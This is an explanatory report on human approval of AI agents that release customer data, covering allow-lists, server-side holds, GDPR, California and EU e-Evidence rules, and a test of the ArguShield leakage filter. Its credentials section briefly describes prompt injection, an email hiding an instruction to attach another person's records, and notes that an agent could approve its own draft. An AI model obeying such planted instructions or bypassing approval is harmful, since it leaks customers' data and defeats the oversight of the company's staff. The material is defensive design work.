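# Human approval before AI agents release customer data

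## What these agents do and where a person comes in

Companies regularly get requests for the records they hold about their customers. A customer may want a copy of her own file, a detective may want a suspect's call history, or someone may ask the support desk which address the company has for him. For a long time an employee handled each request from start to finish, but companies are now handing much of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request for another program to do something, such as look up an account by its number or save a file.

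These agents are fast, but some of their drafts are wrong. Under human approval, the agent may do everything except release the data, and no personal data leaves the company until an identified employee has reviewed it and agreed. Whether this protects customers depends on what stops the agent from releasing data without approval and on how well the employee reviews it.

### From request to release

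When a customer emails her phone company for a copy of her March call records, for example, the agent handling the email goes through six steps.

| Step | What happens | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent works out who is asking, for which data and for what period | Read the request again |
| Identify | The agent matches the name, number or email address to one account | Correct the match and discard everything that came from the wrong account |
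| Look up | The agent calls tools that fetch records from the billing and call systems | Delete the copies |
| Draft | The agent writes the reply and assembles the attachments | Edit or delete the draft |
| Stage | The agent places the finished payload in a queue, ready to go | Withdraw it |
| Release | The company's system sends the file or opens the download link | No reliable way |

Release means making personal data available to someone outside the company. This includes acts that do not look like sending, such as an agent typing a customer's phone number into a public web search. The payload is the exact content, recipient and channel of a proposed release. A company can switch off a download link afterwards, but that only stops people who have not clicked yet. It can ask a mistaken recipient to delete the file, but it cannot check that they did. Even a confirmed deletion would come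 too late if the file gave a woman's new address to the man she moved away from.

A release is wrong if it goes to the wrong person or contains data the recipient should not get. The mistake may happen several steps earlier. For example, the agent may confuse two customers named Maria Lopez when it matches the request to an account. Even if it does every later step correctly, it will produce a complete and well-written reply about the wrong customer. Someone who sees only the draft will find nothing odd in it.

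The natural place for a person to review the release is between staging and release. The payload is complete by then, so the reviewer can see exactly what will be sent, and a refusal only causes a delay because nothing has left yet. However, the agent has already made choices that shaped the payload, so the reviewer also has to check whose account it is. Offices that work by hand put the check in the same place. In MuckRock's *FOIA* (2023), a correspondence over a request for public records, Minneapolis Police Department staff describe four stages: intake, collection, review and production. During review they remove whatever the law keeps from the public, and only then do they format and deliver the rest.

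### Who asks for the data

Customers who ask for their own data often have a legal right to it. European Union law, for example, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. The hard questions are whether the person asking is the customer and whether the file also contains data about someone else. Phone records make the second question harder because every call involves another person and a family plan puts several people on one account.

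Police and courts demand data about people who usually have no say. Microsoft received 27,412 such requests between July and December 2025, or about 149 a day, according to Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk*. It rejected 20% of them. In more than 60% it gave only non-content data such as names, email addresses and IP addresses, and in 5% it gave content such as emails, photographs and documents. According to The Hans India's *Google, Meta Push Back Against ICE User Data Demands*, Google reportedly received around 28,600 US government subpoenas in the first half of 2025, and Meta gave at least some data in 88.8% of US government requests in the second half.

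Microsoft's rejections matter for agent design because a genuine demand can still be too broad. Google and Meta have recently resisted what they see as overbroad demands from the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Hindustan Times' *Tech Giants Ramp Up Resistance to ICE*. If an agent fetches exactly what such a demand lists, the lookup is correct, but the release it drafts may still be wrong. Some demands come from impostors, and some have deadlines of a few hours.

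Support replies are the easiest of the three settings to overlook. A reply such as "your next bill goes to 14 Mill Lane" discloses personal data, though hardly anyone at a support desk thinks of it that way. If the person asking is not the account holder, it is a wrong release. Human approval is also hardest to justify here, because each reply is worth little and the customer is waiting for it.

### A vendor's design: Kodex

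In a recently announced product, the person comes in where the six steps suggest. Kodex runs portals that police forces use to send data requests to companies. Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent, co-founded it in 2021 to help technology firms screen out phony requests (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022). Hackers have also targeted accounts on Kodex, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants*. Kodex's *The Infrastructure Behind Every Government Data Request* (June 30, 2026) previews what the company calls an MCP server. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, which GPO, the US government's publishing office, describes as an emerging industry standard that lets the owner of a system create tools for language models to use.

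With the Kodex server, a company's own agent could pick up incoming requests, fetch the records each one calls for, draft the reply and leave the case ready for a decision. Kodex says it logs every agent action and marks it as agent-driven. A person at the company then reviews the case and approves every send. Kodex's product executive, Jesse Goodman, said in a press release that "the person at the company still decides what gets produced and hits send" (Kodex, 2026).

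Kodex does not list sending among the things its agent can do, and sending is the right step to leave to a person. But this is the vendor's own account of a product it described as not yet generally available. Most importantly, Kodex does not say whether its server would refuse an unapproved send or whether the interface only encourages approval. It also does not say whether the employee who started the agent may approve its draft.

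Kodex already offers a setting that comes closer to enforcement. According to its June product notes (Kodex, 2026), an analyst records "produce" or "do not produce" for each target, meaning each person or account that a request names. The software applies those decisions when it produces the data and keeps a record of what the company shared and withheld. Customers have to turn the setting on.

The agent product has probably not shipped. A caption in the announcement promised it for the third quarter of 2026, which ended in September. In its release notes of August 18, Kodex (2026) listed no MCP server among the new features or in the recap of July's. Its page for developers in autumn 2026 didn't list one either, though it offered services for verifying requesters and producing data, and automatic notices of changes in a requester's status. The data-production service includes a staging step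 in which drafts come up for review before they leave the customer's own systems, but the customer has to build the review process.

API Evangelist's *Kodex*, an entry in a third-party directory, listed an MCP file for the company in July 2026 without explaining what the file does. The listing suggests a launch but is too little to establish one. The legal-software firm Casepoint (2026) did launch a related product that month, for agents that retrieve statuses and reports under the user's own permissions.

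### Three controls and a hold

A company that wants more than a vendor's assurance can put controls at three places along the path from request to release:

> Request → AI agent (**allow-list** on its credentials and tools) → enforcement point (**server-side policy**) → **hold** → **named approver** → enforcement point again, to check the approval → release

An allow-list is a list of what the agent may do, and the system refuses everything that is not on it. It covers the agent's tools and its credentials, the keys that identify it to other systems and determine which records it can open. A phone company might give its agent a key that opens one account at a time, a tool for reading call records, and a tool for saving drafts, but no tool for sending anything. Even a badly confused agent then cannot email a file to anyone, though it can still fill the draft with the wrong records.

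Server-side policy is a set of rules that the system holding or sending the data checks outside the agent, and that the agent cannot change. Every tool call must pass through an enforcement point, where the server allows, refuses or holds it. Many companies instead write "never send without approval" into the agent's instructions. The model usually follows this instruction, but nothing forces it to, whereas a server rule applies whatever the model does. However, rules catch only what someone thought to write down and a program can test.

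Human approval covers much of what the rules cannot settle, such as whether a subpoena is too broad. A named approver is a person with authority to approve or refuse a release. They log in to prove their identity, and the system records the decision under their name. Each approval applies to only one payload. If anyone later changes the recipient or swaps an attachment, the enforcement point should treat the result as a new, unapproved payload. Reviewing releases takes time, and approvers miss some errors.

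A hold means that the server stores a payload but will not deliver it until an authorised person decides. Some payloads arrive with a flag, which a rule, a detector or a person sets to mark an item for closer review. A hold's reliability depends on what happens when something goes wrong, such as the approver being off sick or the program that sets the flags crashing. A system that fails closed refuses the payload or keeps holding it whenever a check breaks, times out or lacks information. Some workflows instead send the payload after a day if nobody has objected, so the approver can object but the release does not require approval.

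### Older ideas behind the controls

Banks already use this kind of approval. Under the maker–checker rule, one employee creates a transaction and a different employee confirms it before the bank carries it out. Requiring two signatures on a cheque serves the same purpose. Maker–checker is a form of separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares an action may not also approve it. Fraud then requires two people to act together, and a mistake goes through only if both people miss it, but each approval takes up a second person's time.

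In a data-release system, the agent is the maker and the named approver is the checker. These roles fit imperfectly because an agent works on someone's instructions. If a support employee tells the agent to prepare a file and then approves that file, the log appears to show two parties, the agent and the employee, but only one person has decided anything.

Allow-lists and failing closed come from fail-safe defaults, a principle computer security engineers have used since at least 1975. Under this principle, a system denies access unless a rule grants it. The alternative is to allow access unless a rule forbids it. If someone forgets to list a permission, the agent can't open a record it needs and somebody soon complains, whereas a forgotten exception lets the agent open a record it should never see, perhaps without anyone complaining.

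### A hypothetical phone company

The company and numbers in this example are hypothetical. A phone company gets 200 requests a day for customer data, from customers, from police and courts, and through its support desk. An agent takes each request as far as staging a draft. If the company sent all 200 drafts as written, 10 would be wrong releases. That is an error rate of 5%, or 50 wrong releases in a five-day week.

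Nobody at the company knows in advance which ten drafts are bad. An approver who reads everything sees 19 good drafts for each bad one, and some of the bad ones look fine. A server rule and a human approver can each catch errors the other misses. A rule that compares the recipient's address with the address on file for the account would stop the mix-up between the two Maria Lopezes, which a tired reader might approve. The same rule would allow a file that goes to the right customer at the right address but includes her flatmate's calls, because both phone lines are on one account. A person has to notice that the second number is not hers.

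## Deciding which releases a person must approve

A company with 200 requests a day has to choose which of its agent's actions wait for a person's approval. If every lookup needs approval, approvers will spend most of their day on steps that cannot hurt anyone. If the company exempts too many actions, wrong releases will go out without anyone checking them. Staff should decide in advance which kinds of action need approval, and the server should enforce their decision. The agent cannot decide this reliably, because it will probably rate a release as routine even when it has picked the wrong Maria Lopez.

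### Four outcomes

Each action the agent proposes gets one of four outcomes: automatic, one approver, two approvers or never. If the outcome is automatic, the server carries out the action and logs it. With one approver, the server holds the payload until a named approver agrees. With two approvers, two different people must approve the same payload. If the outcome is never, the server refuses, and no approver can override it during a case.

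The outcome depends on the kind of data, the recipient, the number of people the data describes, how sure the company is about who is asking, and whether staff can undo the action. The server can apply these criteria in five steps:

1. Check whether the action discloses personal data, changes where later releases will go, or does damage that staff cannot undo. If it does none of these, the outcome is automatic.
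2. Check the bans. If the law or company policy forbids this data in this kind of reply, or if nobody has verified the requester, the outcome is never. The server sorts the action again if someone fixes the problem.
3. Require at least one approver for everything that remains.
4. Require a second approver if the payload contains message contents or a person's location, if it contains the records of more than one customer, or if an emergency has cut the usual checks short.
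5. If the server lacks the information for any step, apply the strictest outcome that the missing information could lead to.

Some actions that do not look like releases also need a person's approval. If an agent changes the email address on an account, no data leaves the company at that moment, but the next file will go to the new address. A thief could get the address changed and then wait for that file.

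### Eight actions at the phone company

The table applies the steps to eight actions at the hypothetical phone company.

| Action | Data | Recipient | People | Certainty about the requester | Can staff undo it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer's March calls | Call records | Nobody outside | One | High: she has logged in | Yes | Automatic |
| Send a fixed "we have your request" reply | None | Whoever wrote | None | Low | No | Automatic |
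| Tell a customer where her next bill goes | Address | Account holder | One | High: she has logged in | No | One approver |
| Send a customer her March call records | Call records | Account holder | One | High: she has just logged in again | No | One approver |
| Send call records for all four lines of a family plan | Call records | Account holder | Four | High: she has just logged in again | No | Two approvers |
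| Give police the name and address behind one number | Name and address | Police | One | High: staff have confirmed the order | No | One approver |
| Give police a phone's location in an emergency | Location | Police | One | Medium: staff have called the station back | No | Two approvers |
| Send a customer a file with her Social Security number | Government ID number | Account holder | One | High: she has just logged in again | No | Never |

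The fixed reply goes out automatically, without anyone checking the sender's identity, because its text is the same for everyone and does not reveal whether the sender is a customer. The ban in the last row comes from regulations published by California's privacy agency (CPPA, 2026) and applies even when the customer has proved her identity.

Whether staff can undo an action mainly separates internal steps such as lookups from releases. It hardly helps to tell one release from another.

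When counting the people in a release, the company should include only those whose lines appear in the file. Every call list also shows the people the customer called, and counting them would mean every call list needed two approvers. The company should also add up what each requester receives over a day or a week. Otherwise someone who wants 40 people's records could avoid a second approver by sending 40 requests about one person each.

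The company could reasonably set some of these rules differently. A second approver roughly doubles the review work, so a company with many family plans might have a program remove the other lines' data first and then have one approver review the rest.

### What the law fixes for customers' requests

The law mostly lets the company decide which releases a person must approve, but it sets deadlines, requires some identity checks and imposes a few bans. Suppose the phone company has customers in the EU and California.

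In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, governs these requests. Article 12 gives the company one month to answer. It can take up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the customer why within the first month. If it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity, it may ask for more information to confirm it.

Article 15 entitles the customer to a copy of her data, but the copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Including her flatmate's calls could do that. The approver should then normally have those calls removed and send the rest, because refusing the whole file would deny the customer data she is entitled to.

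California gives companies 45 days, or up to 90 if they explain the delay to the customer. Under the CPPA regulations, a company that answers such a request must not disclose any of the following:

- Social Security, driver's licence and other government ID numbers
- financial account numbers
- health insurance and medical identification numbers
- account passwords, and security questions and answers
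- unique biometric data, such as a fingerprint scan

The company must still tell the customer that it holds this type of data and give her a way to confirm that its record is right. For example, she might read her number out over a toll-free line and hear whether it matches. If the company withholds part of a file, it must explain why and release the rest. The ban suits a server rule because a program can find most of these fields by name or format. But the ban covers only replies to customers' own requests, so the rule has to check who the recipient is. A court might lawfully order the company to produce a bank account number that the company is barred from sending to the customer.

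Human approval fits easily within these deadlines, since a two-day wait for an approver uses only a small part of a month. Police orders can leave much less time.

### What the law fixes for police orders

Since August 18, 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to send binding orders for data directly to a provider in another (Judge-Raza, *EU e-Evidence*, 2026). Ireland is likely to receive many of these orders because it hosts many technology companies and large amounts of data that may matter in criminal investigations (The Irish Times, *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre*, 2026). The rules cover phone and internet companies, among others, but not banks or insurers.

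The e-Evidence Regulation (European Union, 2023) gives a company 10 days from receiving an order to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. An emergency means an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, including one that would result from an attack on critical infrastructure. Data requested in an emergency order that arrives at 10 p.m. is due at 6 a.m., so a company that wants two people to approve such a release needs two people on call at night. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 2% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*.

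Sending the data too early can also be wrong. For some orders, an authority in the provider's own country receives a copy and has 10 days to object. These are orders for message contents or for traffic data, such as who called whom, when and from where. The provider must normally wait until that authority clears the order or the 10 days run out. An approver who works quickly could easily miss this, so the server should enforce the wait.

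In an emergency, the company sends the data before the authority in its country has to decide whether to object. The company has eight hours to send it, and the authority has up to 96 hours to object. If it does, the police must delete the data or restrict its use. They may already have read it, so the company's approvers are the last people who can stop a bad emergency release before it happens.

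The type of data determines who may sign an order. A public prosecutor can order the release of a customer's name, address and billing details. Message contents and most traffic data require a judge or court to issue or validate the order. In an emergency, a police authority with the right powers may order the release of a name and address first and seek a judge's or prosecutor's approval within 48 hours, but it may not do this for a phone's location. A server rule can check whether the signatory is of the right type for the data requested and stop many invalid orders before an approver sees them.

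The company may lawfully wait in some cases. If an order is incomplete or has an obvious error, the company must say so promptly and keep the data safe. The deadline then stops until the authority corrects or clarifies the order. If the company holds data back for some other reason, it must explain why to the authority before the deadline. A hold on a police order therefore needs its own alarm, so that someone sends the explanation in time.

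In US law, the document investigators need also depends on the type of data. Under the Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on data held by communications companies, investigators can generally get a customer's name, address and call records with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of messages. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history.

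Companies turn these rules into policies that a program can partly check. OpenAI (2026) requires US authorities to present a subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent before it discloses non-content data, and a warrant or equivalent before it discloses content. The request must identify the account unambiguously, name the records and state the period. OpenAI discloses only what the document specifies. It generally notifies the user before disclosure unless the law forbids notice, which gives the user a chance to object.

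Such policies go out of date. Under OpenAI's policy, which took effect in January 2026, authorities outside Ireland generally have to go through government channels to request data from the company's Irish subsidiary. Since August, most EU countries have been able to send orders directly to providers covered by the e-Evidence Regulation. If a company's server still applied a rule like OpenAI's, it might reject a valid order while the 10-day deadline approached.

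### Whether the law requires a human decision

The GDPR does not require a person to approve every release, but Article 22 may require it for some. The article gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when they have given explicit consent.

A release may or may not be such a decision. Sending a customer her own call list probably isn't one, because it doesn't change her legal position. Giving police a suspect's location may lead to his arrest, which is certainly significant. The company could reply that the police and the courts made the decision and it only obeyed an order. But if the agent had to judge whether the order was valid or too broad, the company made a decision of its own. A refusal may be the clearest case, because an agent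 that rejects a customer's request denies her a legal right.

A decision may still count as automated even if a person approves it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, if approvers sign nearly every draft after a glance, a customer could argue that the agent decided. Approvers therefore need the time, information and authority to refuse.

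Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act lists uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and certain kinds of police work. Answering requests for customer data is not on the list, so the requirement probably does not cover an ordinary release agent, though it could if the company used the same agent for a listed purpose. The listed police uses cover only systems used by the police or on their behalf, and a phone company that answers a court order is normally meeting its own legal obligation rather than acting for the police.

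### Checking who is asking

An approver can check every line of a file and still approve a wrong release if the requester is an impostor. So someone has to verify the requester's identity before the draft reaches the approver, and the server should record how they did it.

Under the CPPA regulations, if a customer has a password-protected account, the company may verify her identity through its normal login, but she must log in again just before it discloses her data. The second login protects her if someone else finds her laptop open. If the company suspects fraud on the account, it must not answer the request until it has checked further.

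The proof of identity required from people without an account depends on what they request. Those who ask only which categories of data the company holds may have to provide two reliable details that match its records. For the data itself, the regulations suggest three matching details and a declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, that the requester is the customer. If the company cannot verify the requester, it must withhold the data but must consider whether it can disclose the categories alone. A representative may have to show the customer's signed permission, and the company can ask the customer to confirm it directly.

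Matching personal details works better against strangers than against people close to the customer. A customer's former husband may know her date of birth, her old address and the amount of her last bill, so his getting all three right proves very little. A stronger check uses something he does not have, such as access to her phone. But under the California rules, companies should first use the details they already hold and avoid collecting new ones. They must also delete what they collect for verification as soon as practical, apart from records they have to keep.

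Police requests attract impostors because such a request can give them anyone's records without that person's knowledge. Emergency requests attract them most, because in the US a company may disclose data without involving a court if it believes someone's life is in danger. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who posed as police officers and sent forged emergency requests. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were using hacked government email accounts to send such forgeries.

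Checking the sender's address does not help if criminals write from a real police mailbox. OpenAI requires emergency requests to name the officer, describe the emergency, and explain why there is no time for legal process and how the data would help. These details make the approver's job easier, but a careful forger can supply all of them. The more useful check is for staff to call the police force on a number they find independently and ask whether the named officer sent the request.

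A portal such as Kodex's, which OpenAI requires authorities to use, adds another barrier. But hackers have also targeted accounts there, so a portal login doesn't prove that an officer is genuine. For EU orders, EUR-Lex describes a secure IT system for written communication between authorities and providers. An EU order that arrives by ordinary email should raise suspicion and lead to the same phone call.

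The eight-hour deadline makes these checks harder, since impostors benefit from haste. Staff should therefore make the call first, while the agent is still preparing the draft. If the company releases the data to an impostor, it has a data breach that it may need to report, and someone may already be in danger.

### What regulators advise

Cyber security agencies have given the most specific advice on approval. On May 1, 2026, six agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), according to CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency. They advise that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide when it needs human approval. They want staff to classify the agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

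The five criteria above apply this advice to customer data. The kind of data, the recipient and the number of people affected determine the impact, while uncertainty about the requester makes a wrong release more likely. The agencies also want approval where an error would have serious consequences. One of their examples is network egress, which means data leaving an organisation's network, as it does when customer data is released. They say agents should stop and pass the matter to a person when the situation is uncertain.

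However, the agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out an agent that reads call records, even if a person approves every release, because the agent has already opened the sensitive data by then. A company that builds such a system anyway should at least limit the harm the agent could do before the approval step.

The agencies suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, with a human added only when the stakes are high. This protects customer data poorly, because if the first agent picks the wrong account, a second agent that reads the same case file may well accept the mistake. The guidance rests on expert judgement and made-up scenarios, and the agencies do not report how many errors human approval stops.

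The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, says in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter on AI agents, that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information when an agent does the work. The phone company therefore cannot blame its agent for a wrong release. The ICO also warns that if organisations reduce human oversight, even gradually, harm may go unnoticed for longer.

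The ICO suggests that companies could have an agent ask a human for permission when it needs personal information. A person would then approve the lookup, well before any release. This would protect customers even if the agent never sent anything, because the agent could not open their records without permission. At the phone company, though, it would add an approval to nearly all 200 requests. It makes more sense for a few kinds of data that the agent rarely needs, such as location history.

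### Every release or only the risky ones

The steps above require a person to approve every release of personal data, even a billing address. Many people who design such systems would call this excessive and require approval only for risky releases. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used wording close to this view on July 24, when it recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". On August 11, after an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended more broadly that a human review, approve and monitor what agents do. The difference between the two recommendations matters less for customer records, because customers' call lists are clearly sensitive.

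The case for requiring approval only for risky releases is that approvers have limited attention. Someone who has just approved 50 correct billing addresses may approve the next police order without checking it carefully. Requiring approval for every release also makes customers wait, sometimes for information that is already on their last bill.

The case for requiring approval of every release is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones are risky. The server sorts drafts by risk using information that comes partly from the agent. If the agent matches a draft to the wrong Maria Lopez, the server could classify that draft as low-risk. Detectors that flag suspicious drafts can help, but they may rely on the same wrong match. Requiring approval every time also makes audits easier, because any release without a logged approval is a violation.

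Reviewing every draft can stop more wrong releases than reviewing only some, even if approvers catch a smaller share of the errors in what they read. Suppose that 120 of the phone company's 200 daily drafts are support replies, and that errors are equally common in all kinds of draft. Six of the ten wrong releases are then support replies. If approvers read all 200 drafts, suppose they catch half of the wrong ones, which is five. If they read only the other 80, they have two and a half times as long for each. Suppose they then catch 80% of the four wrong ones in that group, or 3.2 on average.

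The answer can change if some errors do more harm. Let a wrong support reply do 1 unit of harm and any other wrong release do *k* units:

- Approving everything prevents 0.5 × (6 + 4*k*) = 3 + 2*k* units.
- Approving only the other drafts prevents 0.8 × 4*k* = 3.2*k* units.

The narrower review prevents more harm if *k* is greater than 2.5. These catch rates are invented, and different rates would change the threshold. But the choice always depends on how much better approvers perform when they read less, and how much less harm the exempted errors do. The second is hard to know because releasing a billing address, for example, is usually harmless, but not when the customer is hiding from someone.

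The company can avoid part of the dilemma by having an ordinary program answer simple questions instead of the agent. When a customer logs in to her account page, the program can show her the billing address for that account. It does not have to work out who she is from an email or choose between two people with the same name. The CPPA regulations also let a company answer full access requests through a secure self-service portal, provided that the portal discloses everything the customer is entitled to and meets the rules on security and verification. If the account page handled 80 of the 120 support questions, approvers would read 120 drafts a day instead of 200, and the agent would still release nothing without approval.

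It is safer to require approval for all remaining replies at first and exempt a kind of reply only after checking its record. The joint guidance of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommends giving agents more independence in stages and taking it back after failures. The record for each kind of reply has to be long. If staff carefully recheck 300 randomly chosen replies of one kind and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At 120 replies a day, a 1% error rate would still mean about one wrong release a day, with no person checking replies to stop it.

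## Limiting the agent's credentials and tools

An approver sees the payload only after the agent has read the customer's records, so approval can stop a bad file from being released but can't limit what the agent opens or enters into other tools before then. An allow-list on the agent's credentials and tools can set those limits.

Limits on an agent's credentials and tools matter most when the agent goes badly wrong, because it can still do only what they permit. For example, someone can hide an instruction in an email, such as "also attach the records for this other number", and the agent may obey it. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and CyberScoop reports that some companies admit they may never solve it.

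### Building the list

A company can build the list in five steps:

1. Give the agent its own identity.
2. Issue a short-lived credential for each case.
3. List the tools the agent may use.
4. List the records, fields and argument values it may use within each tool.
5. Leave the release function off the list.

Giving the agent its own account takes longer than letting it log in as an employee, but the log can then show which of the two opened a record. CyberScoop reports that the joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies recommends a verified, cryptographically secured identity for each agent. If an employee started the case, the credential should name both her and the agent, so that the server can refuse her approval of a draft her own agent prepared. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper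 from the US standards agency NIST, proposes exploring such links between agents and the people they act for. One candidate standard is OAuth, which lets one system give another a temporary key with limited rights instead of a password.

If the phone company has a million customers, a thief who steals a permanent key to the customer database can open a million accounts for as long as the key works. A key for one case limits the thief to one account and expires after, say, 30 minutes. The key can expire while the draft waits for an approver, because the agent has finished by then. If the approver sends the draft back, the server issues a new key.

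The agent should not choose which account the key opens, because it could pick the wrong Maria Lopez and receive a valid key to her records. If the customer has logged in, the server can take the account from her login. If she has only sent an email, an employee or an ordinary program should confirm that the account is hers before the server issues the key.

Each tool on the list should do one narrow job. A tool that can run any database query or any command on the computer makes the rest of the list almost pointless. Arguments, the values the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a phone line or a date, should be limited too. Wherever possible, the agent should pick them from fixed choices rather than write free text.

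An agent that is denied the release function should also be denied every other tool that could release data, including those that create download links, search the web or change a customer's email address. Hiding the "send" tool is not enough, because the agent's key might still work on the mail system. A separate program should send approved payloads with a key that the agent never holds.

Booth and colleagues leave open how a company can give an agent only the access it needs if nobody can fully predict what it will do. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the public's comments and is still collecting more, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses SI, for "super intelligence", instead of AI. The question is easier to answer for customer-data requests than for most work, because the requests resemble each other. A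 company can review several hundred finished cases, note which records and fields its staff opened, and base the agent's initial access on those.

### The phone company's list

Suppose a customer logs in and uses a form to request the March 2026 call records for her own line, which the company's system labels line A. The server opens case 4471 and gives the agent a key with these permissions:

| Tool | What the agent may fill in | What the tool returns |
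|---|---|---|
| Read request | Case 4471 | Her message, the line and the month |
| Read account summary | Case 4471 | Her name and the lines on her account |
| Read call records | Case 4471, line A, dates in March 2026 | Date, time, length and the other number |
| Save draft | Case 4471, a standard reply and the call file | Confirmation |
| Pass to a person | Case 4471 and a reason from a fixed list | Confirmation |

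The agent has no tool for sending, approving, searching the web or editing an account. It cannot type in a recipient either, since the server copies the address from the account when the agent saves the draft. The server would treat these two calls differently:

```
Permitted: read_calls(case=4471, line="A", from="2026-03-01", to="2026-03-31")
Refused:   read_calls(case=4471, line="A", from="2025-03-01", to="2026-03-31")
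```

The refused call covers thirteen months of records, although the customer requested only one. Reading the extra year of records would not release them, but refusing the call prevents the agent from putting them in the file by mistake. The server logs the refusal, and the agent can correct the dates or pass the case to a person.

This works well because the customer used a form. If she had described the period in an email, the agent would have had to interpret her words, and the server could only have enforced a looser limit, such as a maximum of three months. The restriction to line A also depends on the company having a record of who uses each line. If it knows only who pays for the account, it cannot tell her line from her flatmate's, and an approver has to notice the flatmate's calls. Rules that depend on context, such as what the agent has already read in the case, belong in the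 server-side policy.

### Borrowed permissions or separate endpoints

Two products announced in 2026 show opposite ways to set an agent's access. Both descriptions come from the vendors.

In Casepoint's design, every request runs with the logged-in employee's existing permissions, so the agent cannot open anything the employee could not. The company does not have to write a second set of permissions, and a clerk's agent automatically gets less access than a manager's.

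Giving an agent an employee's permissions is risky because companies set those permissions with human speed and judgement in mind. A support employee may have access to a million customer accounts because any of those customers might call, but she opens perhaps 40 a day. An agent with her permissions could open thousands. If she may send files, her agent may be able to send them too, and an agent that runs under an approver's login might approve its own draft. Bansal warns in *Building privacy-safe MCP servers* that an AI connected to an organisation's systems "inherits their access but not their controls". Casepoint's first version mainly retrieves statuses and reports, which limits the harm, but the company says it will add functions as it learns what read and write access customers' agents need.

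iDenfy, which checks people's identities for other businesses, has built a connector to Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. It uses separate endpoints, the addresses at which a system accepts requests, and these have no access to personal data. They return only statuses, dates and other non-personal information, so names, document numbers and photographs cannot reach the model, according to The Paypers. The connector has its own access key, and each customer chooses "view" or "edit" access for each area of data. Unused connections expire after seven days, which is short for a business connection but far longer than a key for one case needs to last.

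With this design, a compliance team can ask why most applicants fail their checks without exposing any applicant's data. But the agent cannot draft a reply that contains this data, because it never sees it. By contrast, a competing connector pulls live data on identities and transactions, and people can use it to draft regulatory reports, according to Anthropic's product listing *Sumsub*.

As a compromise, the phone company could let the agent choose the line and the dates, and have an ordinary program fetch the calls and build the file. The agent would receive only a notice that the file was ready, so no call record could leak through its other tools. However, the agent could no longer help the approver by pointing out, for example, that half the calls seemed to come from someone else's phone.

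A badly built connection may not check permissions. Bansal writes that by mid-2025, researchers at the security firm Knostic had found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the public internet. They tested 119, and every one accepted requests without checking who sent them.

### Personal data inside permitted calls

Some agents need tools that belong to other companies, for example to book a courier for a paper copy. Anything the agent enters into such a tool leaves the company, so even a permitted call can release customer data that should have stayed private. This can easily happen through free-text fields. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) reports that Shayesteh and Wilson examined 2,344 specifications for tools that work with OpenAI's custom chatbots and found that 36.9% had at least one loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "context".

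ArguShield is a program that checks each value in a tool call before the call is sent. It checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient should have it, then applies fixed rules. It sends values that pass all three checks and removes those that the task does not justify or that the recipient should not get. If a value may help but nobody has clearly authorised its release, as with a phone number from the user's stored profile, the program holds it until the user confirms. For example, a hotel might receive the dates at once and the phone number after confirmation, but not the home address.

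Fu and Fu tested the program with four AI models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Half were everyday tasks, and half had stricter limits on who should receive what. The leakage columns show how often values that the program should have removed or held for confirmation went out anyway. The figures are averages across the four models.

| Protection | Leakage, everyday tasks | Leakage, high-risk tasks | Completed, everyday tasks | Completed, high-risk tasks |
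|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction to the model | About 4% | About 4% | 75% | 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The instruction reduced leakage more than ArguShield did, but the agents then failed a quarter to a third of the tasks, probably because they also withheld values the tools needed. ArguShield held about one value in five for the user to confirm, and its completion figures are for a user who approved them all. If the user refused them all, agents still completed about 93% of the tasks. Fu and Fu simulated these decisions, so the test does not show how real people would respond.

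ArguShield also reduced leakage on material that Fu and Fu had not written. With tool definitions from 26 real MCP servers, leakage fell from 84% to 3%. On 123 tasks from an existing test of web agents, leakage fell from 75% to 13%, while the task completion rate fell from 96.7% to 93.5%.

Most of the remaining leaks were minor. In the everyday tasks, ArguShield let through 55% of the preferences and scheduling details it should have stopped, 7.5% of the contact details, addresses and account identifiers, and 2% of the medical, financial and similarly sensitive values. Fu and Fu class an address as moderately sensitive, which is reasonable for a hotel booking but too low for a customer who is hiding from someone. ArguShield does not check the agent's final reply, so it would not have examined the call file in case 4471.

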